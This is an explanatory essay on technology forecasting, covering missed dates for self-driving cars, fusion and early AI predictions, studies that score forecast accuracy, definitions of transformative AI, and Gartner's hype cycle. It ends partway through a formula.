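# Technology forecasts, hype cycles and unmet promises about transformative AI

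## What it means for a technology to miss its promised date

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, or how many people will use it, and by what date. Governments, companies and investors rely on these predictions to decide what to fund. Many are now about artificial intelligence (AI), and the boldest are about transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Earlier technologies give reason for caution. Self-driving cars took longer than officials expected, and fusion power has still not arrived some seventy years after technologists thought it might be close. Many people conclude that they should discount promises about AI too.

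Whether a technology has missed its promised date depends partly on the kind of statement that set the date. A forecast states what will happen by when, ideally with a probability, and its maker aims to be right. A promise is a statement about the future by someone who gains if others believe it. The two can overlap, since a company founder may sincerely believe the date on a slide for investors. To check either one, a reader needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the statement came true.

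### The claim at its strongest

Steven Novella, a Yale neurologist who writes about scientific skepticism, noted in *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021), an essay for the New England Skeptical Society, that a decade of predictions had converged on the 2020s as the time when self-driving cars would be ready for mass adoption. In 2016 Anthony Foxx, then US Secretary of Transportation, declared that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021. He gave an exact year but left "everywhere" undefined, though on any ordinary reading he was wrong. By 2021, drivers had assistance features that still required them to sit at the wheel and pay attention.

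Novella thought this predictable. He grouped self-driving cars with fusion reactors, gene therapy, stem-cell therapy, the hydrogen economy, flying cars and artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Technologists in the 1950s thought fusion reactors might be close, and the joke in the field is now that fusion is 30 years off and always will be. Gene therapy looked close to a revolution in the 1990s, until a few cases of severe side effects, one of them fatal, held the field back for about two decades.

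Novella describes three phases that complex technologies go through. In the first, hype, expectations exceed what the technology can do. In the second, disappointment, people lose faith and some declare that the technology will never work. These two phases resemble the rise and fall in the hype cycle, the curve of expectations that the research firm Gartner publishes. The third phase can end in several ways. The technology may fade, remain unused until some other invention makes it practical, or settle into a niche. Researchers may also finish developing it with little public attention, so that it seems to arrive suddenly, decades later than promised.

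A careful skeptic can make a strong argument from this. Technologies of this kind usually arrive later or have smaller effects than promised, and the people who set the dates were often well informed. AI belongs to the same class and has disappointed before. So unless someone can show why AI is different this time, a sensible reader should expect any promised advance to come later and have less effect than forecast.

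The weakness of Novella's argument is that he started from a technology that was late and looked for others like it, so his cases show that lateness is familiar but not how often it happens. He wrote that the pattern does not occur with every technology, and he mentioned the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of schedule. He also had "little doubt" that self-driving cars would succeed, at least to some extent. His essay is therefore a better reason to doubt promised dates than to doubt that the technologies will arrive.

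### Four things a date can refer to

Calling a technology late requires first defining what counts as its arrival. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded the robot maker iRobot and once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, took this up in August 2026. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) argues that people jump between four different time scales and so make badly wrong predictions.

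The first is the research idea. Brooks estimates that an idea needs ten to twenty years, and sometimes far more, to become a solid laboratory demonstration, meaning a system that works at least once under conditions its makers chose. His main example is the neural network. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943 and around 1960 settled on the variety used today, but neural networks did not overtake rival methods of labeling images until 2012. Large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, came about a decade after that. Once a technique is solid, people often rush to work on it, and a major refinement appears about every six months. Outsiders mistake this pace for the pace of the whole process.

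Hype changes faster, and Brooks gives no fixed duration for it. In mid-2025 he saw no advertisements on San Francisco buses for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A year later he had trouble finding AI advertisements on buses for anything else. Hype can fade just as quickly, as it did for blockchain and the metaverse.

The third is deployment at scale, meaning regular use of a system by paying or dependent users outside its makers' control. For software, Brooks allows 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, even though an extra copy costs almost nothing. Linux, the free operating system that now runs most back-end systems and billions of phones, began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer. Brooks first sat through a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 he still called the scale of the leading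 US robotaxi service tiny. In an earlier post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he described a research contribution he had made 40 years before, now central to drones and mobile robots, which took 30 years to start becoming practical. One reader of the 2026 essay suggested that firms buying automation ask the supplier for separate evidence of a successful demonstration, of repeatable operation on the intended task, and of a rollout to other sites, because people call all of these "deployment".

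The last time scale is how long a technology takes to reshape the economy. Brooks estimates that domestic electrification, commercial aviation and the shipping container each needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale to do so.

These durations are one experienced engineer's estimates from examples he picked, and they look less reliable than the order of the stages. The fifty-year estimate is the least certain. In Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), the economist Shane Greenstein follows the commercial internet from the excitement of 1995 to 2025, by which time it had become part of the wider economy's infrastructure. If that counts as reshaping, it took thirty years at most.

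A reader raised a broader objection in the comments, saying that cars took 50 years to become commonplace, but the cycles are surely getting shorter, and generative AI might take ten. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, that people had made it in every case he described, and that nothing supported it except a wish to be living at a special moment. He is entitled to ask for a reason, but a wish to believe something isn't evidence against it. Counts of users and firms would show whether adoption has sped up, and neither of them cited any.

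Human genetics shows how far apart two of these dates can fall. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, Congress heard that it would finish by the end of 2005. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, reports that it finished two and a half years early and under budget. The project had a clear criterion for completion, since NHGRI says a "finished" sequence meant no more than one error in 10,000 bases (the letters of the genetic code) and only a small number of short gaps. The medical benefits took longer. In 2000 President Clinton said it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation, a prediction that can't be late yet because it allowed two generations. Ten years after he spoke, genomics had delivered relatively little of medical use, as the science writer Matt Ridley recalls in a column, *We overestimate the impact of innovation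 in the short term but…*. According to Novella, gene therapy was only in 2021 getting back to where people had thought it was in the 1990s. The genome was therefore sequenced ahead of schedule, but treating patients by altering their genes ran about two decades late.

### What would count as transformative AI

The same ambiguity affects the term at the center of the debate. Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in any of three ways:

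- It could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that itself drives a transition on that scale.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI could become the main driver of such a transition.

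Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. This is a full forecast because it gives both a date and a probability, although he called even the detailed definition of transformative AI "far from precise".

Whether a forecast has missed its date depends on whether it was about AI's development or its impact. The test about jobs and wages concerns what AI systems can do, and they could pass it well before firms reorganized around them. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, explained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that the forecast was for AI developed by 2036. The full impact might come later, as long as it was more or less locked in by 2036, so an economy that still looked familiar that year would not refute the forecast.

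Muehlhauser also found that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes levels of transformation for a similar reason. Consulting firms were already describing AI as transforming business, and governments with enough money could already run widespread surveillance, but these effects fell far short of an industrial revolution. The same promise of "transformative" AI can therefore seem early or very late, depending on which meaning a listener has in mind.

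### Late, smaller or never

Unmet promises come in three kinds. Some technologies arrive late, as gene therapy did. Some arrive in a reduced form. Others never arrive.

The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil has sorted failed inventions along roughly these lines in a book that Achintya Rao reviewed in *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*. One of Smil's groups holds inventions that looked set to dominate and did not, among them airships, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. These were working technologies. Airships carried cargo and passengers in the early twentieth century, and planes then took over the future that their builders had expected. Another group holds inventions "that we keep waiting for", such as the Hyperloop, Elon Musk's scheme for sending passenger capsules through a tube at very low pressure. The general idea is more than two centuries old. (Smil's remaining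 group, inventions like leaded petrol that worked and then did harm, has to do with side effects and not with dates.)

When a technology misses its promised date, it is hard to tell whether it is late or will never arrive. Brooks reports that all the companies formed to commercialize the Hyperloop have shut down, but the idea has come back repeatedly over two hundred years and may come back again. Physics can rule out some technologies, and economics can make others very unlikely. Novella and two of his brothers, in *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future*, give the example of the space elevator, a cable from the equator to orbit. It may not be strictly impossible, but it would need materials nobody has, a single bomb could destroy it, and an easier way of reaching orbit may make it pointless.

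Each kind of failure needs a different correction. Suppose someone promises an effect of size *S* by year *T*. If technologies usually arrive late, the reader should replace *T* with *T* + *d*, where *d* is the typical delay, and leave *S* alone. If their effects are usually smaller than promised, the reader should multiply *S* by some fraction. If many never arrive, the reader should lower the probability of ever seeing the effect. The phrase "discount the promise" doesn't distinguish between these corrections, but a person who plans for a ten-year delay will act quite differently from one who plans for nothing to happen.

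### Amara's law

The best-known summary of the pattern is that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run, which implies that its effects are delayed. Most writers call this Amara's law, after Roy Amara, who for many years headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization in California.

Amara's authorship is uncertain. Ridley quotes Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, as saying that Amara had voiced the idea long before then and that it probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo adds that Amara considered it an observation more than a law and was uncomfortable having his name on it. Vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s. The computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider printed one in 1965, in a footnote to *Libraries of the Future*. Shortly after he had finished writing about how fast computer memory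 might grow, manufacturers announced memories of 18 million bits per unit, and he remarked that "a modern maxim" applied. If it was already a maxim, Amara may only have made it more precise. Brooks credited the saying to the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke in his slides for *Robotics*, a talk from around 2008, but to Amara in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), written for MIT Technology Review.

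There are decent reasons to expect forecasts to be too optimistic in the short run and too pessimistic in the long run. Greenstein argues that engineers underestimate short-run friction, such as procurement rules, training, departments with conflicting budgets, and users attached to their routines. In the long run, they underestimate how much progress accumulates as thousands of firms experiment and build on one another's results. Digital music followed this pattern. MP3 compression worked, but nobody had licenses or a payment system to go with it, and after the legal fights over the file-sharing service Napster, an observer could reasonably have decided that digital music was overblown. Two decades later, streaming had reorganized the industry. Brooks's favorite case is GPS. The US military began launching its satellites in 1978, nearly canceled the program several times in the 1980s, and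 first used it for its intended purpose, the precise delivery of munitions, in 1991. GPS now helps synchronize the US electrical grid.

The law is hard to test because it doesn't say how long the short run and the long run are. An early disappointment confirms the first half, a later success confirms the second, and if the success has not come, a defender can say that the long run has not started. Brooks asked in 2017, "How long is the long term?" The versions that do give lengths disagree. Licklider's maxim contrasts one year with five or ten. Bill Gates's 1996 version, recorded in the quotation collection WIST (2023), contrasts two years with ten. Ridley thinks that people expect too much over the first ten years and too little over the first 20, and get it about right at 15.

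In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 or so the internet's economic impact would prove no greater than the fax machine's. He underestimated the internet seven years ahead, which fits the law if we use Licklider's time spans. Whether it fits under Ridley's depends on the starting date. If we count from the excitement of 1995, 2005 ends the decade in which people are supposed to expect too much, but if we count from the first visions of cyberspace in 1984, as Ridley does, it falls in the period when they are supposed to expect too little. AI raises the same difficulty, because most forecasts of its capabilities made between 2022 and 2025 proved too slow within a few years.

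Once the short run and long run have fixed lengths, it is easy to test whether optimism changes with distance. The IMF (2019) did this for forecasts of economic growth. Forecasts made three years ahead overestimated growth by 0.7 percentage points on average, and long-range forecasts by 1.2 points. Optimism therefore increased with distance, the reverse of what Amara's law would suggest. This result concerns economic growth and does not carry over to AI. The same test for technology would need forecasts that specify years and an agreed way to decide whether each one came true.

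## The record of dated predictions about AI and other technologies

AI researchers have made dated predictions since the field began. The field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and a year later one of its pioneers set a deadline that people still quote. Skeptics of current AI forecasts often point to these early ones. Muehlhauser (2016) read many of the originals in context and found that several were more modest than their reputation suggests.

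### Predictions from 1957 to 1970

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. He also expected computers to write music that critics would take seriously. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, notes that the strongest chess programs were still well below master level in 1968. No computer took the title until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction.

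By then chess also mattered less. Some early researchers had believed that anyone who worked out the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought. But according to *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history of computing column in Communications of the ACM, programmers eventually mastered the game with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks. The milestone came late and brought much less than people had expected in 1957.

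The mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges and odds, which makes his record easier to follow. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he predicted that such machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, around 1994, give or take ten years. His target date had moved back 16 years in the eight years since 1962. His final range ended in 2004, and no such machine had been built by then.

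In 1961, Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Neither prediction has a clear test for whether it came true, but the second was wrong on any ordinary reading.

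Other scientists disagreed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks like pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. Two years later he said machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, heard Minsky make several optimistic bets at a 1961 panel and asked, "Will I live so long?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of AI methods, which Muehlhauser judged half a century later to be largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He thinks that anyone who had spent more than 40 hours studying the field in the 1960s would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. This judgment benefits from hindsight, as he partly concedes, but a careful reader in the 1960s did have skeptical experts to consult.

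### Funding after the disappointments

Governments responded to the missed hopes by cutting funding, sometimes sharply. In 1966 an advisory committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so. The US government then canceled all its funding for machine translation, according to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. They also write that research money for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing soon after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had certain limits. Neural networks later overtook their rivals, so funders had abandoned an approach that eventually worked.

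The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of James Lighthill's 1973 report on the field. At about the same time, DARPA, the US military's research agency, reduced its spending on AI. Some histories date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and low expectations, from these decisions. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson agrees that basic research suffered, but recalls that the promise of applications kept overall funding up. He calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

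Much of that boom came from expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

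Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded by forming a research consortium to protect its competitiveness, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Both governments committed money long before anyone could check whether Japan's plan would succeed. The ten years ended in 1991, and the column in Communications of the ACM describes an AI winter that lasted through the 1990s and into the early 2000s.

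There is little evidence that this second collapse was another failed prediction of human-level AI, although people often cite it as one. Muehlhauser concluded that the promises of the early 1980s mostly concerned narrow commercial products, and companies did expect too much from these. But a search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computer power, so the 1980s add very little to the list of missed dates. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel near the height of the boom, where senior scientists urged their colleagues not to repeat the overclaiming of the 1960s.

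### Famous quotations in context

One of the most quoted early predictions may have been invented. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could travel around the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

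All this makes Darrach an unreliable source, but it doesn't establish what Minsky believed in 1970. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take from four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so dates from 1981. In late October 2026, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still listed "three to eight years" as a falsified forecast by Minsky, without mentioning his denial.

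In 1960 Simon did write his most famous sentence, a prediction that in twenty years' time machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". The passage is about comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine ends up with the tasks at which it is relatively best. Simon distinguished what would be technically possible from what would make economic sense, and he expected people to keep jobs that required dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service work. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI. The context makes Simon's employment forecast much milder, but his technical claim was still wrong, since in 1980 machines could not do most human work at any price.

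Later writers have made Simon's prediction bolder. The column in Communications of the ACM says he predicted "general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade", which is half the time he allowed and a higher level of ability than he described.

Simon and Minsky did not speak for the whole field either. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence were asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (rounding takes the total to 101%). The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half chose dates that proved too early, though the most cautious answer was also the most common. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. The survey is small, but it includes people who would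 never have published a date of their own and so would be missing from a collection of quotations.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster named one. When a forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjustment.

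The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Among the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked the same as those of laypeople and as past failures. They also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

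Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and laypeople was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that their published data had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently used a column about method, in which "expert authority" meant that a prediction relied on expert judgment without further reasons. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. As a result, five people, including Good and Brooks, appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by group.

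| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build general intelligence were the most optimistic group, and mainstream AI researchers were half as likely as they were to choose the 10-to-25-year range. Some of these percentages are based on very few predictions. The recount also can't show that experts were more accurate than laypeople, because human-level AI had not arrived and nobody could score most of the dates.

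The preference for roughly twenty years remains after the correction, and it is the origin of the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The joke fits the predictions of the 1960s but was premature for later ones, because 80 of the 95 predictions had not yet failed in 2012, and a twenty-year forecast made in 2011 runs until 2031. The collection is also narrow and best records the opinions of a few communities. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts made by individuals and found that 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, in which the interviewer asked everyone for a date.

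### Brooks's public scorecard

Few forecasters go back and score their own predictions. Brooks published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He dated some events "no earlier than" (NET) a certain year, others "by" a certain year, and a few both ways. He marked the least likely events "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

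In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well, though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He found this ironic because he thought many readers in 2018 had taken him for a pessimist. He had predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and large language models fit that description in 2023. He admitted that he had had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. He most clearly underestimated SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later.

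A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is a weaker test than it looks, because it is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. It is correct even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted in 2018 that robots able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing, would come no earlier than 2028. In Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he marked this correct a year and a half early, but said he had been "way too optimistic" about research funding and that the real date was "much, much further away". He now considers his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, wildly optimistic, but still expects to score them as "not wrong".

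A long run of correct "no earlier than" (NET) forecasts can show that a skeptic was not too skeptical, but not that he knew when anything would happen, since he is equally right if the event comes in 2028 or 2128. Brooks also did not attach probabilities, which would have let readers tell a bold NET date from a safe one. Predictions with both an earliest and a latest date test timing much better. Brooks expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. He was right about the earliest date but wrong about the latest, because in 2026 one of the two companies in the business was still building new vehicles and the other had paused its flights for two years.

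In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for technologies that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted, but not in the form companies had promised. His main example is driverless taxis that rely on remote human helpers. The category is useful because it shows when a promise has come true in a reduced form, which a simple yes or no would hide. It also lets him excuse a missed prediction, because he decides afterwards how much reduction is too much. He has used this discretion against himself once, though, when he agreed to count taxi services with remote helpers toward his prediction about fifty cities.

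His list focuses heavily on machines that move about in the physical world, and he wrote some of its spaceflight entries in response to announcements by SpaceX's chief executive. The list is good evidence that such announcements were too early in 2018, but it covers far fewer claims about what software would be able to do.

### How often technology forecasts come true

Several researchers have scored forecasts about technology in general. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise made little difference. Forecasts of a technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself, and people who predicted that nothing would change were no more accurate than people who predicted change.

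Four later studies used more explicit rules. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined the hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested which features of a forecast are associated with accuracy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Carie Mullins (2018), one of Fye's co-authors, checked long-range forecasts from 16 documents by the UN, NASA, RAND and others. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory looked at what writers in the 1990s had expected of ground warfare in 2020, drawing on reports, a magazine article and a novel.

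| Study | Sample | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges rated each from 1 to 5, and the average had to be 2 ("a good prediction") or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | The event happened within 30% of the forecast's length, either side of the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
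| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts, ten or more years ahead | Same 30% rule, or within the range if the forecast gave one | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | Between 4 and 10 experts per statement, with partial credit, judged whether a tested system existed anywhere | Average score 0.76 |

These results range from 14% to 76%, and the scoring rules explain much of the gap. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds only if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. If the technology arrives in 1995, the forecast fails, just as it would if the technology never arrived. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived. They also accepted systems that had passed their tests but that no army had bought, on the reasonable ground that armies often wait for a war before they buy. Their figure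 would have been lower if they had required deployment.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to set a date too late as too early, and so did Mullins, which seems to contradict the popular view that forecast dates tend to be too early. But Mullins could measure the error in years only for events that had happened, which was 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis. The balance between early and late therefore holds for technologies that do arrive. Forecasts of technologies that never arrive are too optimistic, and counting them would shift the balance toward optimism.

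Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time in Mullins's data, below the 21% she calculated for random guessing. She nevertheless concluded that every method beat guessing, because her test had failed to show that any of them was worse, which is a much weaker result. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study. The events in it that did happen came six years earlier than predicted on average, partly because the study included some odd items. For example, it forecast a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, which describes the bazooka of 1942.

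Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that their hundred innovations were very likely. It is not obvious what probability they meant by "very likely", but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, estimated it from their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 5/6, or about 83%, so each item on the main list should have been likelier than that. At least 83 of the hundred should have come true, but about 45 did.

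Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright found that about 80% of forecasts in computing and communication were right, against less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for forecasts about information technologies and 0.65 for forecasts about technologies with physical effects, and Fye and colleagues saw a similar advantage for computers and robotics. The economist John Kay, who also compared the 1967 forecasts with what happened, argued in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that anyone who had projected the trends of 1966 forward would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics.

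This difference matters for the argument that AI will be late because fusion and gene therapy were. That argument depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one, and AI could as easily belong with computing. But Albright explained the difference by noting that computing already had steady trends in cost and capability by 1967, which forecasters could extend. Simon and Good had no comparable trend in machine intelligence.

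### How lists of failures select their cases

Most people know the record of AI forecasting from lists of embarrassing quotations. Like Novella's examples of late technologies, these lists cannot show how often forecasts fail. A list of 55 failed predictions would look the same whether they came from 100 forecasts or 1,000. Albright's study avoids this problem because Kahn and Wiener had fixed the full list of 100 predictions in advance.

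Published AI predictions are a selected sample even before anyone compiles them. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable, and he suspects that skeptics had less reason to write one down. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that the median predicted date could be around two decades earlier because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and might be up to another decade earlier because predictions of near dates are more likely to be published. These estimates are informed guesses, but they suggest that the median of volunteered predictions could be decades earlier than the median from a broad survey.

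Lists of failures also omit the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked for such cases when checking the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's *Technology Review*. Only four of the picks had reached sales of more than $10 billion, while eight technologies the magazine had not picked also had large sales. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* adds mobile phones and computers, whose success surprised even some of the people who made them. Someone who discounted every promise would have been wrong about these technologies.

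The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels its entries "falsified" or "open" and has no label for forecasts that came true, so its failure rate among settled cases is 100% by design. Some of its verdicts are also doubtful. It counts the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence as false from 2023, because he wrote "within thirty years". According to Communications of the ACM, Vinge gave 2030 as the latest date, which would leave the forecast open. The Archive also marks as false a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Its evidence is that the number of American radiologists has grown. That counts against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but judging the forecast itself would require comparing how well software and radiologists read scans.

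## The hype cycle and whether technologies follow it

The record of predictions with specific dates shows how often forecasts miss, but not what happens to a technology after people lose faith in it. Gartner's hype cycle treats disappointment as a normal stage that comes before useful products. If that is right, a slump in enthusiasm for AI would be weak evidence about its future, but it would be a serious warning if most disappointed technologies never recover.

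Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the curve in 1995 in "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle", a research note advising companies on when to adopt a technology. From Arse to Elbow's blog post *The AI Hype Cycle* (2024) compares the curve to a wine vintage chart, which shows buyers whether a bottle is too young, ready to drink or past its best.

According to David Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about cryptocurrency, Fenn adapted her graph from a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had noticed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before a company's computing department can do anything useful with it. He thought that only some technologies would go on to succeed, and that a buyer could recognize them by asking early users whether the technology had worked.

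### How Gartner draws the curve

The horizontal axis measures a technology's maturity and the vertical axis its visibility, as Linden and Fenn (2003) explain in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. The curve has five stages:

- **Technology Trigger.** A breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release attracts attention, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist.
- **Peak of Inflated Expectations.** Media coverage grows and small vendors crowd in, but the first products are expensive and awkward, and almost nobody has adopted them. Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, although the chip inside would probably end up costing about $5.
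- **Trough of Disillusionment.** Some early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and vendors merge or close.
- **Slope of Enlightenment.** Companies learn where the technology helps and where it doesn't. At the start of this stage, often well under 5% of the potential market has adopted it.
- **Plateau of Productivity.** Mainstream adoption begins, typically once about 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology or is doing so.

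Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle by consensus. They judge mainly by the amount of hype at first, and rely on it less as they learn more about performance and adoption. A technology can therefore be at different stages for different uses. In 2003, speech recognition was on the slope of enlightenment for call centers but in the trough of disillusionment for desktop computers.

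Technologies also move through the cycle at different speeds. Linden and Fenn allowed five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a "fast-track" one, and one or two decades for a "long-fuse" one. Fast-track technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghost" technologies basically work, but too few people want them, and others become extinct before they reach the plateau.

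These exceptions make the account more realistic but much harder to refute, because Gartner has names for technologies that never peak, peak several times, or never recover. Yet the same report presents the chart as establishing that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. That claim covers only the first half of the curve, but a reader who sees the whole curve will easily assume that the recovery is inevitable too.

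### Two curves added together

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web*, explain the hype cycle's odd shape as a combination of two familiar curves. The first is a bell-shaped curve of hype, which rises as excitement spreads from person to person and falls when people run into the technology's limits. The second is an S-shaped curve of maturity, which rises slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

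They describe the two equations in words. The standard formulas for curves of these shapes are:

*H*(*t*) = *h* · exp(−(*t* − *p*)² / 2*w*²)

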